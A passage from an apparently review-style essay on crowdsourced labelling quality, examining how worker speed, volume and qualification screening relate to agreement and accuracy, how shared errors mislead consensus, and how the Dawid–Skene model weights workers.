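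In the other task, workers rated the sentiment of short texts. Among workers with high approval rates, the middle groups did worse than those at either end. The study concludes that requesters could lower the minimum to 2,500 approved tasks without losing much quality, and perhaps lower it further for some tasks.

Each group had 15 people, so these results are rough. If nine people in a group do well, the true share could be from about 32% to 84%, so the U-shape may be due to chance and 2,500 is not a precise threshold. Self-selection also affected the document task. While 216 people completed it, 657 opened it and returned it unfinished, and this happened more often in the groups that scored best. Experienced workers may have done well partly because they had learned which tasks to turn down.

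Robinson and colleagues compared newcomers, who had completed fewer than 50 tasks, with experienced workers, who had completed more than 100 and had an approval rate of at least 95%. In their survey, 79% of the newcomers and 81% of the experienced workers passed all four attention checks. The newcomers answered a personality questionnaire slightly more consistently but took 18 minutes on average instead of 13.

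The experienced workers got 2.0 of three well-known reasoning puzzles right, compared with 1.3 for the newcomers. But three-quarters of the experienced workers had seen the puzzles before, compared with about a quarter of the newcomers. Gold questions can have the same flaw if a requester reuses them, because prolific workers will remember the answers.

These were surveys, not labelling tasks, and Mechanical Turk changed afterwards. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, found that workers there in 2024 missed many attention checks even with a 95% approval rate. They didn't test the effect of requiring a minimum number of past tasks, so it is unclear whether newcomers were still as good as experienced workers by then.

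A short paid trial on the actual task is a better entry requirement because it measures the skill the requester needs and takes a newcomer at most an hour instead of two months. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* recommends combining such a trial with a low minimum number of past tasks.

### When high volume is a warning

Piece rates pay workers for quantity, so a very high total can mean that a worker has found a way to complete tasks without thinking about each one. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes workers who mass-produced attempts to provoke a chatbot by changing a few words in a template.

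Even honest and accurate workers can cause problems if they supply too much of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three datasets of sentences or questions written by crowd workers. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A language model trained to recognise the most prolific writers could identify this person's questions well, with an F score of 0.8.

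The researchers then trained a model to answer the science questions and tested it on questions by writers whose work it had never seen. For all five groups of these writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than in an ordinary random test. The exact size of the largest drop is uncertain because that group had written only about 44 questions.

These writers might have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific writers and moved a small share of each one's questions from the test data to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the three datasets, which suggests that the model had been learning individual writers' habits. The change was marginal in the third dataset, which was far larger and had 380 writers. These experiments used free writing and a model from 2018. A worker who only picks labels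 leaves fewer personal patterns in the data, but can still have a consistent bias, such as preferring long answers.

A few workers can produce much of a human-feedback dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the company's data at an early stage. Anthropic sensibly used volume to decide whose work to check first. According to *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), five people supplied half of the feedback for WebGPT, a question-answering system from 2021.

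A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that workers' biases are independent and vary equally. The bias of the whole dataset is then the average of the workers' biases, weighted by each person's share of the labels, and its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared shares. For *N* people who contribute equally, that sum is 1/*N*. The dataset therefore averages out personal bias only as well as

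1 / (sum of squared shares)

equal contributors would. If five people supply half the labels, the sum is at least 5 × 0.1² = 0.05, so the dataset is worth at most 20 equal contributors, however many others took part. If 20 people supply 80%, the limit is about 31. Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't raise either number.

A requester can check for this problem by retraining the model without the most prolific worker's labels, or by testing it on data from workers who contributed nothing to the training set. Some platforms, including the marketplace that Jain and colleagues studied, let requesters limit how many tasks one person can do.

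Limiting how many items each worker can label can lower accuracy. In the earlier example, if the requester stops the worker who is right 95% of the time at 100 photos and gives the other 810 to people who are right 70% of the time, the share of correct labels falls from about 93% to 72.5%. Limits therefore make more sense for questions of taste, such as which chatbot answer is better, than for questions with a right answer that the prolific worker usually finds.

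## How the relation changes among highly qualified workers

For difficult work, requesters often require a qualification, such as a minimum approval rate, a passing test score or Amazon's Masters status, and then compare speed and volume only among the workers who have it. If this requirement excludes most of the hasty workers, the drift-diffusion model predicts that the rest will differ mainly in skill, so the fastest should be the best.

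No published study seems to have found that the relation between speed and agreement has opposite signs in an open crowd and among highly qualified workers on the same task. Some results suggest that it does not reverse. Sigurdsson and colleagues required an approval rate of at least 98%, but their slower workers still spotted slightly more of the actions in each video. Good and colleagues and Burger and colleagues both admitted only workers who had passed a test, and in both studies the most prolific workers still did somewhat better.

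### How a bar can reverse the sign

A reversal is certainly possible, as this invented crowd of 100 workers shows:

| Group | Workers | Time per item | Agreement with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 40 s | 65% |
| Practised workers | 30 | 15 s | 85% |
| Hasty veterans | 20 | 8 s | 78% |

The 50 faster workers agree with the consensus 82% of the time on average, and the 50 slower ones 65%. If everyone in a group is identical, the correlation between time and agreement is −0.90. The requester then requires at least 75% agreement, which removes the novices. Among the remaining workers, the slower ones agree with the consensus seven percentage points more often than the faster ones, so the correlation becomes positive, although nobody has changed how they work. A requester who learned from the open crowd that fast workers are better, and then gave the most work to the fastest qualified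 workers, would favour the hasty veterans.

A different mix of workers gives the opposite reversal:

| Group | Workers | Time per item | Agreement with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless clickers | 40 | 6 s | 55% |
| Practised workers | 30 | 15 s | 85% |
| Careful newcomers | 30 | 30 s | 78% |

In the second crowd, the correlation starts at +0.68 because the fastest workers are the careless ones. The same 75% bar removes them. The fastest workers who remain are the practised ones, who are also the best, so the correlation becomes negative. Most of the evidence on lightly screened workers fits this crowd better than the first, since slower workers usually do slightly better. If screening reverses the relation in practice, it probably turns it from positive to negative more often than the other way round.

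Both examples assume the bar works perfectly. Suppose the requester of the first crowd tests everyone on 50 items and admits those who match the consensus on at least 38. About 3 of the 50 novices will pass by luck, along with 29 of the 30 practised workers and 14 of the 20 hasty veterans. On later work, the correlation among these 46 people is about −0.5, so there is no reversal. The three novices are so slow and so often wrong that they outweigh the difference between the other two groups. With 200 test items, a novice would have about a 1 in 500 chance of passing, and the reversal would normally appear.

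The relation between time and quality can also reverse without distinct groups of workers, if quality rises with time and then falls. In Maddalena's experiments, labels agreed best with the experts' when workers spent about 5 to 25 seconds on a document. If a qualification requirement removed most of the workers who spent less than 5 seconds, more time would mostly be associated with worse labels among those who remained.

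Even workers who are trying can take extra time for different reasons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two chatbot responses before choosing the better one. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other (p = 0.001), while going back and forth between the responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed (p = 0.002). Both habits take time, so once careless workers are removed, whether slower work is linked to better or worse labels could depend on how much of the remaining variation in time comes from checking and how much from indecision.

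### One task, eight crowds

*An Analysis of Human Factors and Label Accuracy in Crowdsourcing Relevance Judgments* (Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling, 2013) gives the fullest comparison of open and qualified crowds. Mechanical Turk workers read scanned pages from old books and judged whether each page was relevant to a topic, such as the sinking of the Titanic. Trusted judges had already supplied gold labels for the 800 pages, which covered eight topics, and had marked about 40% of them relevant. The researchers asked workers to type the last word of each page to catch people who clicked without looking.

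They ran the job eight times, once for each combination of three choices:

- 10 or 25 cents per task
- 5 or 10 pages per task
- an open call, or a bar of more than 95% approval and more than 100 approved tasks

Each run produced 2,400 accepted labels, three per page, for a total of 19,200 across all runs. The qualification requirement was modest by Mechanical Turk's standards. Experienced workers could also join the runs without it, and 32 of the 348 workers took part in both kinds of run, so this is not a comparison of novices with veterans.

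The researchers flagged workers who typed fewer than 30% of the last words and averaged less than 20 seconds per page. They then rejected any of these workers' tasks that failed the same two tests, and other workers redid them.

| | Open call | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Labels requested, including rejected tasks | 13,590 | 12,630 |
| Labels rejected | 3,990 | 3,030 |
| Rejected labels that were wrong | 78% | 47% |
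| Rejected labels left blank | 2,303 | 125 |
| Time per page in rejected tasks | 8.58 s | 10.37 s |
| Accepted labels that were right | 60% | 66% |
| Time per page in accepted tasks | 52 s | 56 s |

The filter removed mostly wrong labels from the open crowd, but slightly more right labels than wrong ones from the qualified crowd. Kazai and colleagues concluded that requesters should adjust such filters to the type of worker. They also noticed that poor workers in the open crowd left many questions unanswered, while poor qualified workers, who still had a reputation to protect, filled in most of the answers but clicked at random. Both groups skipped at least 90% of the last words.

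Most of the gap between the 78% and the 47% comes from how many answers careless workers left blank, so it doesn't show that hurried work is much better when qualified people do it. The study measures accuracy as the number of right labels divided by the number required, which counts a blank as wrong. Without the blanks, the rejected answers were right about 52% of the time in the open crowd and 55% in the qualified one. In both crowds, the rejected answers were also right less often than the accepted labels, so there is no sign of a reversal.

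Careless work was still harder to catch in the qualified crowd, because a requester can see a blank and ask someone else to fill it in, but a random click looks like any other label. Part of the extra 1.8 seconds per page in the qualified crowd's rejected tasks may be the time it takes to click an answer. If so, reputation made careless workers slower but not more careful, which would make time a less useful signal.

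Two of the qualified runs suggest that extra time per page made little difference to accuracy beyond a certain point. Both paid 25 cents per task. Workers with 5 pages per task took 61 seconds per page and were right 71% of the time, while those with 10 pages took 38 seconds and were right 70% of the time. But each task also included instructions and a short questionnaire, which added more time per page when the task had only 5 pages. Workers chose which runs to join, so the two runs may have attracted different people.

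In the study, screening changed how accuracy related to a signal other than speed, workers' ratings of their own knowledge of each topic. In the open crowd, accuracy fell from 56% among those who claimed minimal knowledge to 33% among those who claimed extensive knowledge, perhaps because careless workers clicked on the most flattering answer. In the qualified crowd, accuracy was between 60% and 67% at every level of claimed knowledge. Light screening therefore made a strong sign of inaccurate work almost useless, and the same could happen to speed.

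Kazai and colleagues did not report the correlation between each worker's time and accuracy. They considered time a weak predictor in their data because it also depended on whether people typed the last words. The filter used both time and those words, so its results don't isolate the effect of filtering on time alone. The study also used gold labels, so it is only indirect evidence about agreement with the consensus, though kappa among the accepted labels was higher for qualified workers (0.29) than for the open crowd (0.20).

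### Twelve workers out of 200

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, set a much higher bar. They wanted Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries of documents consistently, and they started with 200 people in the United States with an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. These workers then faced two tests:

1. In the *qualification task*, they studied examples and judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary also appeared in the article. One document told them to ignore the task and choose particular answers, and 62 people missed this instruction. Only 26 passed the whole test, 8 of them without a mistake.
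2. The *endurance task* took about an hour. Workers rated 40 summaries on a scale from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the important points. Nineteen people started it and 12 finished.

The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle rating scales and any number of raters. In a final job, workers compared summaries with a reference summary. Eight of the 12 completed it within a week, and their alpha was 0.534. The researchers also opened the job to workers who had the same kind of approval record but had not taken the tests. These 276 workers had an alpha of 0.080.

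Those 276 people were already highly qualified by most requesters' standards. The researchers tried to raise agreement among them by keeping only those who had finished at least three tasks and had taken longer than the estimated reading time. This left 25 people, and alpha hardly changed.

This is one of the few direct tests of speed and volume among workers with excellent records, and it suggests that neither signal was much use. But the test has two weaknesses. The filter used both signals at once, so one could have helped while the other did harm. The filter also assumed a slow reading speed of 130 words a minute. At that speed, 500 words take almost four minutes, while someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about two. The filter may therefore have removed some good workers who read quickly.

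Among the workers who passed both tests, one agreed much less with the others and had submitted most of the endurance tasks in less than the estimated reading time. Without this worker's ratings, the group's alpha on that task rose from 0.396 to 0.454. Very fast work was therefore probably still a bad sign in this case, even after two rounds of screening. But the researchers checked this worker's times because the agreement was low, and did not check how well all the fast workers agreed, so some of the other 11 may have been fast and still given good ratings.

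The endurance task tested volume, and it is hard to tell how much it improved quality. Agreement was already higher among workers who had made no mistakes in the qualification task (0.443) than among those who had made a few (0.358). The workers who quit the endurance task left too few ratings for a good comparison with those who finished. The task may have identified workers who were willing to do more work rather than those who were better at it.

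High agreement did not prove that the 12 workers were accurate either. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their group's scores and the experts' was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the two sets of scores were related.

### Masters and regular workers

The result that looks most like a reversal comes from Łajewska and Balog (2023), in *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search*. Workers read a question and a passage, and highlighted the parts of the passage that answered the question. Five workers from each of three groups did this for every passage:

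| Workers | Median time per passage | Agreement | Similarity to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk Masters | 63 s | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Prolific | 154 s | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Regular Mechanical Turk workers | 182 s | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Agreement here is the length of text that all five workers highlighted, divided by the length that any of them highlighted. Similarity to experts is an average F score. The Masters took about a third as long as the regular workers and did far better on both measures. They were also faster than the experts, three PhD students whose median time was 96 seconds.

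In a second version of the task, workers first picked out the relevant sentences and then highlighted text within them. Masters were again faster (305 seconds versus 977) and agreed more (0.47 versus 0.35).

These figures compare Masters with other groups, so they can't show whether fast Masters agreed more than slow ones. In the first invented crowd, the experienced groups are faster and agree more than the novices, but among the experienced workers, the slower ones agree more. The same could be true of these Masters.

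The researchers flagged highlights that didn't fit with those of at least two other workers, then reviewed the submissions by hand. They accepted 90% of the Masters' work and 50% of the regular workers', so the true difference between the groups may have been larger than in the table. Recorded times on Mechanical Turk can also include time in a queue, which could explain part of the gap in speed.

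For their full dataset, Łajewska and Balog selected workers with a test instead of requiring the Masters award. They chose the best 15 of the 20 people who completed it and gave them feedback throughout. On the passages from the first experiment, groups of three of these workers reached an agreement of 0.38, compared with 0.25 for the three experts, even though the workers were offered a $2 bonus for finishing each batch within 24 hours. But the workers also discussed difficult passages in a chat channel, so their labels were not fully independent.

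Other researchers who compared Masters with regular workers also preferred the Masters. *Lessons Learned from an Experiment in Crowdsourcing Complex Citizen Engineering Tasks* (2014) reports that Masters were significantly less likely to submit junk, but that requiring the award made the job take much longer. The delay was probably because fewer people could accept the tasks, so it doesn't show that individual Masters worked slowly. *Prompted LLMs as Chatbot Modules for Long Open-domain Conversation* (2023) describes regular workers who gave a chatbot average scores of 99% even though it clearly repeated and contradicted itself. The Masters in that study also needed an approval rate above 99%, so the award may not explain all of the difference.

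Workers with Mechanical Turk's Masters qualification are not always attentive. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reports an experiment with 564 Masters who had an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks, 22.3% of whom failed at least one of three attention checks. Such a group still contains enough careless workers to affect the relation between time and quality.

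*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that Amazon stopped awarding the Masters qualification, so requiring it excluded everyone who had joined after 2019. By the time MTurk closed, every Master had been there for more than six years. Results from such long-standing workers may not apply to people who qualify for a new platform by passing a short test.

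The human-feedback literature offers little direct evidence about how speed and volume relate to quality among highly qualified workers. Anthropic recruited Masters for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but the paper does not report whether the faster ones agreed more. Workers held their own conversations with a chatbot and chose between its responses, and other workers reviewed those choices. People who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between responses was harder, which could make good workers look bad. Anthropic also discouraged repetition, and suspected that people who had done the task many times had more unusual conversations. If so, the best workers could have high volume but low agreement because they gave themselves harder items.

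*How Annotation Trains Annotators* provides weak evidence of a small difference between experts and non-experts. As the annotators sped up between the two rounds, agreement rose slightly among the experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and barely changed among the non-experts, from 0.290 to 0.286. These figures show how people changed with practice, so the fastest experts may not have been the ones who agreed most.

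### Weaker relations and false reversals

Screening makes any relation harder to detect because the remaining workers are more alike. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a job that screened workers in two ways. Workers had to get at least 70% of the test questions right, and the researchers removed anyone who took less than 180 seconds on a page. The data therefore excluded both the worst and the fastest work.

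If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, and the bar selects on only one of the two variables, the new correlation is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

where *r* is the correlation before screening and *u* is the share of that variable's standard deviation that remains. Take the correlation of 0.227 between time and recall in the video study. If a stricter bar halved the spread in recall, *u* would be 0.5 and the correlation would fall to about 0.12. A study with 150 workers has about an 80% chance of detecting the original correlation, but it would take about 580 workers to have the same chance of detecting the weaker one. In a group of 12, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

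In this formula, *r′* always has the same sign as *r*, so range restriction alone weakens a relation but does not reverse it. A real reversal requires either different kinds of workers in the crowd, as in the invented examples, or a curved relation.

A false reversal can come from *selection on the outcome*, which means choosing workers or answers partly by the quality the study is meant to explain. Imagine 100 workers, with 25 in each of four groups: fast and accurate, fast and inaccurate, slow and accurate, and slow and inaccurate. Speed and accuracy are unrelated here, because half of the fast workers and half of the slow workers are accurate.

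- If the requester dismisses only the workers who are both fast and inaccurate, all the remaining fast workers are accurate, compared with half of the slow ones. Faster workers now look better.
- If the requester dismisses only the workers who are both slow and inaccurate, all the remaining slow workers are accurate, compared with half of the fast ones. Slower workers now look better.

Both policies resemble real ones. Kazai and colleagues rejected work that was done quickly and contained too few typed words, so the fast work that remained came disproportionately from people who had done the typing check. Comparing speed and accuracy among the accepted labels would probably make fast workers look more accurate than they are. Other projects reward both speed and quality. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), four annotators received a raise from $15 to $18 an hour because their group consistently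 exceeded the minimum speed and had good agreement. If a requester used the same criteria to decide whom to keep, but let high agreement make up for a slow pace, the slow workers who stayed would be unusually good.

Selection can also create a link between volume and quality, because workers who do badly may leave early. In an experiment by Hata and colleagues, most such workers did so when they were shown a 96% pass mark.

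The worst problem arises when researchers use the same labels to choose workers and to measure their agreement. Zhang and colleagues tried MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from how well their labels match everyone else's. Keeping the 19.2% of workers with the highest scores gave an alpha of 0.380. Keeping only 7.6% gave 0.754, higher than the alpha for the group that had passed both tests, but left 12 of the 30 tasks without any ratings. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the method removed people for disagreeing. The 12 workers who passed both tests were chosen for their work on earlier tasks, so their agreement on the final job is much more convincing.

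### A test that could show a reversal

To find a real reversal, a researcher would first give every worker a qualification test but let even those who failed continue. Everyone would then label the same new items, or a random selection of them, with timers built into the page. The researcher would divide each time by the item's median time across workers. No one would reject any work or impose a minimum time until the analysis was complete.

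The consensus would have to come from the same panel of other people for both groups, because agreement could otherwise change just because the consensus did. For example, a worker might be right 85% of the time on questions with two possible answers, with mistakes independent of those in the consensus. That worker would agree with the consensus on 71% of items if the consensus were right 80% of the time, and on 81.5% if it were right 95% of the time. Gold labels on some items would show whether a change in agreement was also a change in accuracy.

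The researcher could then fit one equation to all the workers:

agreement = b₀ + b₁·log(time) + b₂·Q + b₃·Q·log(time),

where *Q* is 1 for workers who passed the test and 0 for the others. The slope for time is *b₁* among those who failed and *b₁* + *b₃* among those who passed, and a reversal means that these two slopes have opposite signs. It isn't enough for *b₃* to differ from zero, since the relation could be strongly positive in one group and weakly positive in the other. To show that screening changed the sign for a requester, the researcher would also compare the slope for the whole crowd with the slope above the bar. Volume would need its own analysis, with a limit on how many items people could choose to do or a record of why they stopped.

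Existing data may help show whether the relation between time and agreement differs for highly qualified workers. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers compared each pair, and the dataset records how long each person took. A researcher could therefore examine both groups on the same pairs. But having a degree is different from passing a test of labelling skill, only 227 people took part, and about a quarter of the judgments were ties.

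Even if the fastest workers in a qualified group were clearly the most accurate, they could still make more mistakes if a requester rushed them. The people who labelled dogs for Lim and colleagues had all passed a test, yet they were much more accurate with one second of viewing time than with a tenth of a second.

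## When a worker is right and the consensus is wrong

Requesters who screen workers by agreement with the consensus assume that people who often disagree with it are often wrong. This assumption is reasonable when workers make independent mistakes, but it can fail badly when most of them make the same mistakes.

### Independent and shared errors

When mistakes are independent, more accurate workers agree more with any consensus that is usually right. On two-way questions, a worker with accuracy *p* and a majority with accuracy *q* then have

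agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Each extra percentage point of a worker's accuracy adds 2*q* − 1 points of agreement with the majority, where *q* is the proportion of items the majority labels correctly. If the majority is right 90% of the time, a worker who is ten points more accurate than another agrees with it eight points more often.

Suppose 20 out of 100 photos contain a misleading cue, such as spilt red paint that looks like blood. The majority labels all 20 of these incorrectly and the other 80 correctly.

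| | Right on 80 ordinary photos | Right on 20 misleading photos | Accuracy | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 95% (76 photos) | 90% (18 photos) | 94% | 78% |
| Typical worker | 95% (76 photos) | 30% (6 photos) | 82% | 90% |

The skilled worker agrees with the majority on the 76 ordinary photos they get right and the 2 misleading ones they get wrong, for a total of 78. The typical worker agrees on 76 ordinary photos and 14 misleading ones, for a total of 90. A requester who required 85% agreement would dismiss the better worker and keep the worse one. If the mistakes had been independent, the formula would have given 76% agreement for the skilled worker and 69% for the typical one.

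A few misleading items are enough to cause this. Suppose the skilled worker is also more accurate on ordinary photos, at 98% against the typical worker's 95%. The typical worker still agrees with the majority more often once misleading photos make up about 5% of the total.

Workers can make the same error without copying each other, because the same photo misleads each of them separately. Hiring more workers makes the consensus on misleading photos worse. A majority of three typical workers is right about such a photo 22% of the time, while a majority of fifteen is right only 5% of the time.

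*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a paper on combining answers from AI systems, gives a general formula for the effect. If each of *N* voters has accuracy *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two voters' correctness, the variance of the share of right votes is

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*.

When *ρ* is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as more workers vote. Otherwise it never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*. In the photo example, *ρ* is about 0.46 for two typical workers, so the result from even a thousand of them varies about as much as the result from two independent workers.

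Workers who consult chatbots may share errors too, since AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, describe errors that people share. Most people they asked said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because it is a large and historic city. The minority who disagreed probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. The researchers also asked art professionals to price artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority priced it that high only 10% of the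 time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that knowledge once for every voter.

Prelec and his co-authors asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would vote, then chose the answer that got more votes than predicted. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while people who said no expected to be in the minority, so the correct answer, "no", got more votes than predicted. Giving more weight to confident people didn't help, because both sides were about equally sure. Across 490 questions, Prelec's method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge questions, which were the only ones given to Mechanical Turk workers. The method also requires a second answer to every question, which would slow down labelling.

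When most workers make the same error, faster workers can be less accurate but agree more with the consensus, or the reverse. If the skilled worker in the photo example takes 20 seconds per photo and the typical one takes 10, the slower worker is more accurate but agrees less with the consensus. Similarly, in the drawing by Christoforou and colleagues where the red dots stood out, anyone who took the time to count would have disagreed with the majority. If the skilled worker instead recognises spilt paint at a glance and takes 5 seconds, the faster worker is more accurate but agrees less.

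### Why a fast worker might disagree

A fast worker with low agreement may be careless, but there are other possibilities, and working time can't tell them apart.

| Reason for disagreeing | Score on gold items | Answers to repeated items | Where the disagreements fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Near chance | Often change | On easy and hard items alike |
| Default answer | Good only where the default is right | Stay the same | Wherever the consensus is another label |
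| Shortcut that others don't use | Good except where the shortcut misleads | Mostly stay the same | On items with a particular feature |
| Expertise | Good even where the consensus is wrong | Mostly stay the same | On items that need special knowledge |
| Different reading of the instructions | Poor on one kind of item | Mostly stay the same | At the boundary between two labels |
| Different values | Often no agreed gold label | Mostly stay the same | On particular topics |

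Gold items give the most direct evidence, but only if they include items on which the consensus is wrong. Both workers in the photo example label 95% of the ordinary photos correctly, so they would look equally good if the requester chose only obvious photos as gold items. On ten misleading photos, one would get about 9 right and the other about 3.

An expert can make this comparison by labeling only the items where the worker and the consensus disagree. On a two-way question, exactly one of them is right about each of those items. The worker's accuracy is the consensus's accuracy, plus the share of all items where only the worker is right, minus the share where only the consensus is right. The skilled worker disagrees with the majority on 22 photos and is right about 18 of them. An expert who checked those 22 would find that the worker is 14 percentage points more accurate than the majority.

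Asking workers to label the same item twice helps to identify guessing. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into the item's difficulty, the person's lasting tendencies, and noise that changes between attempts. In one example, two people judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. One answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times, so momentary inattention is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Someone who changes their answer about whether Venus is closer to the sun than Earth was more likely tired or distracted.

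A person who clicks at random on items with two choices repeats their earlier answer half the time, so their chance of matching at least 16 answers out of 20 is below 1%. But someone who always clicks "acceptable" is perfectly consistent, so a requester needs gold items as well. The repeats should come far enough apart that workers don't remember their earlier answers.

Default answers are easiest to spot in the pattern of a worker's labels. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) studied data from the game Phrase Detectives, in which seven players had confessed to spamming. These players almost always chose the label for something newly mentioned in the text, which is the most common right answer. Their median accuracy was 55%, compared with 89% for 19 established good players. But a low score alone was poor evidence of spamming, because the best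 spammers scored about 74% and the weakest good players about 59%.

Written reasons can show that a dissenting worker has a valid answer. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to paste two or three sentences from the page as support. If a worker disagrees with a gold label, the excerpt may reveal a valid alternative or a mistake in the gold label. Asking for excerpts also improved accuracy, even when the researchers ignored them.

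Workers who had done at least 20 of these tasks took 29 seconds on average, compared with 27 without the excerpts. People who found the excerpts slow may have quit before reaching 20, so the excerpts could add more than two seconds. In an earlier study with trusted annotators, marking reasons doubled the working time. Kutlu and colleagues expected that inventing a plausible reason for a random answer would take at least as much effort as doing the task honestly. A chatbot can now invent one in seconds, which makes a good excerpt weaker evidence of careful work.

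Finding the cause matters because the remedies differ. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends feedback, retraining or removal for people who don't follow the instructions, and better instructions when the original ones left the answer unclear. Dismissing a worker over an ambiguous instruction leaves the instruction ambiguous for everyone else.

### How the Dawid–Skene model weights workers

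A requester without gold labels can try to estimate each worker's reliability from the labels alone. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to measure errors in patient records when the true answers were unknown. Like BCCTime, their model estimates a confusion matrix for each worker. A computer can fit the model as follows:

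1. Start with the votes as a rough guess at each item's true label.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth, and estimate every worker's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a small example of step 3. In terms of photos, suppose that 20% are inappropriate and three workers label one of them:

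| | Calls inappropriate photos "inappropriate" | Calls acceptable photos "inappropriate" | Label for this photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 75% | 40% | inappropriate |
| Worker 2 | 65% | 30% | inappropriate |
| Worker 3 | 90% | 20% | acceptable |

If the photo is inappropriate, these three answers have weight 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. If it is acceptable, they have weight 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability that the photo is inappropriate is therefore 11%, even though two of the three workers said it was.

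The model also handles spammers well. If a worker calls 90% of photos "inappropriate" regardless of what they show, their answer multiplies both weights by the same number and cancels out. A biased worker can still be useful, because the model can correct for a steady tendency to call too many photos inappropriate.

Paun and colleagues compared the model with majority voting. On Phrase Detectives, the model was right 94% of the time and majority voting was right 88% of the time. On the 800 sentence pairs from Snow and colleagues, the model was right 92% of the time and voting 90%, and on two other tasks from that study the model did no better than voting. Bad workers account for part of the model's advantage. In a simulation from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the model's lead narrowed to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points when the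 group had no deliberately wrong annotators.

However, the model assumes that workers' answers are independent once the true label is fixed, and misleading photos break this assumption. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls it the model's key assumption. If most workers are typical, the starting guesses follow the majority, so the model first estimates that the skilled workers are right 78% of the time and the typical ones 90%. With the simple weight log(*a* / (1 − *a*)), a skilled worker's vote then counts for about 1.3 and a typical worker's for about 2.2.

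Suppose three skilled workers label a misleading photo correctly and two typical workers label it incorrectly. A simple majority vote gives the right label, but the weighted vote gives the wrong one, by 4.4 to 3.8. The next round counts this photo as further evidence against the skilled workers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the model's reliance on agreement between workers as "a popularity contest for labels".

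*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Reader 2 disagreed with both of the others on 78 X-rays, compared with 34 for Reader 1 and 33 for Reader 3. A model of the Dawid–Skene type estimated that Reader 2 wrongly reported thickening in 3.5% of healthy men, compared with about 1% for each of the others.

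Reader 2 may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that this reader may have used different criteria, or that Readers 1 and 3 may have made the same mistakes. The data can't show which explanation is right. With three readers and two labels, the model has seven unknowns and the data provide only seven independent counts, so none are left to test the assumption that the readers' errors are independent. Four or more readers make a test possible, though it may miss a real violation.

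Newer models allow for some correlation between workers. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, tested such a model against other methods on 17 datasets, and it had the highest average accuracy. Still, a method that uses only labels can't always tell a shared mistake from the truth. Even knowing how confident people are may not be enough. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions on which perfectly rational people would give the same votes with the same confidence, even though the right answers differed.

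### Disagreement as information

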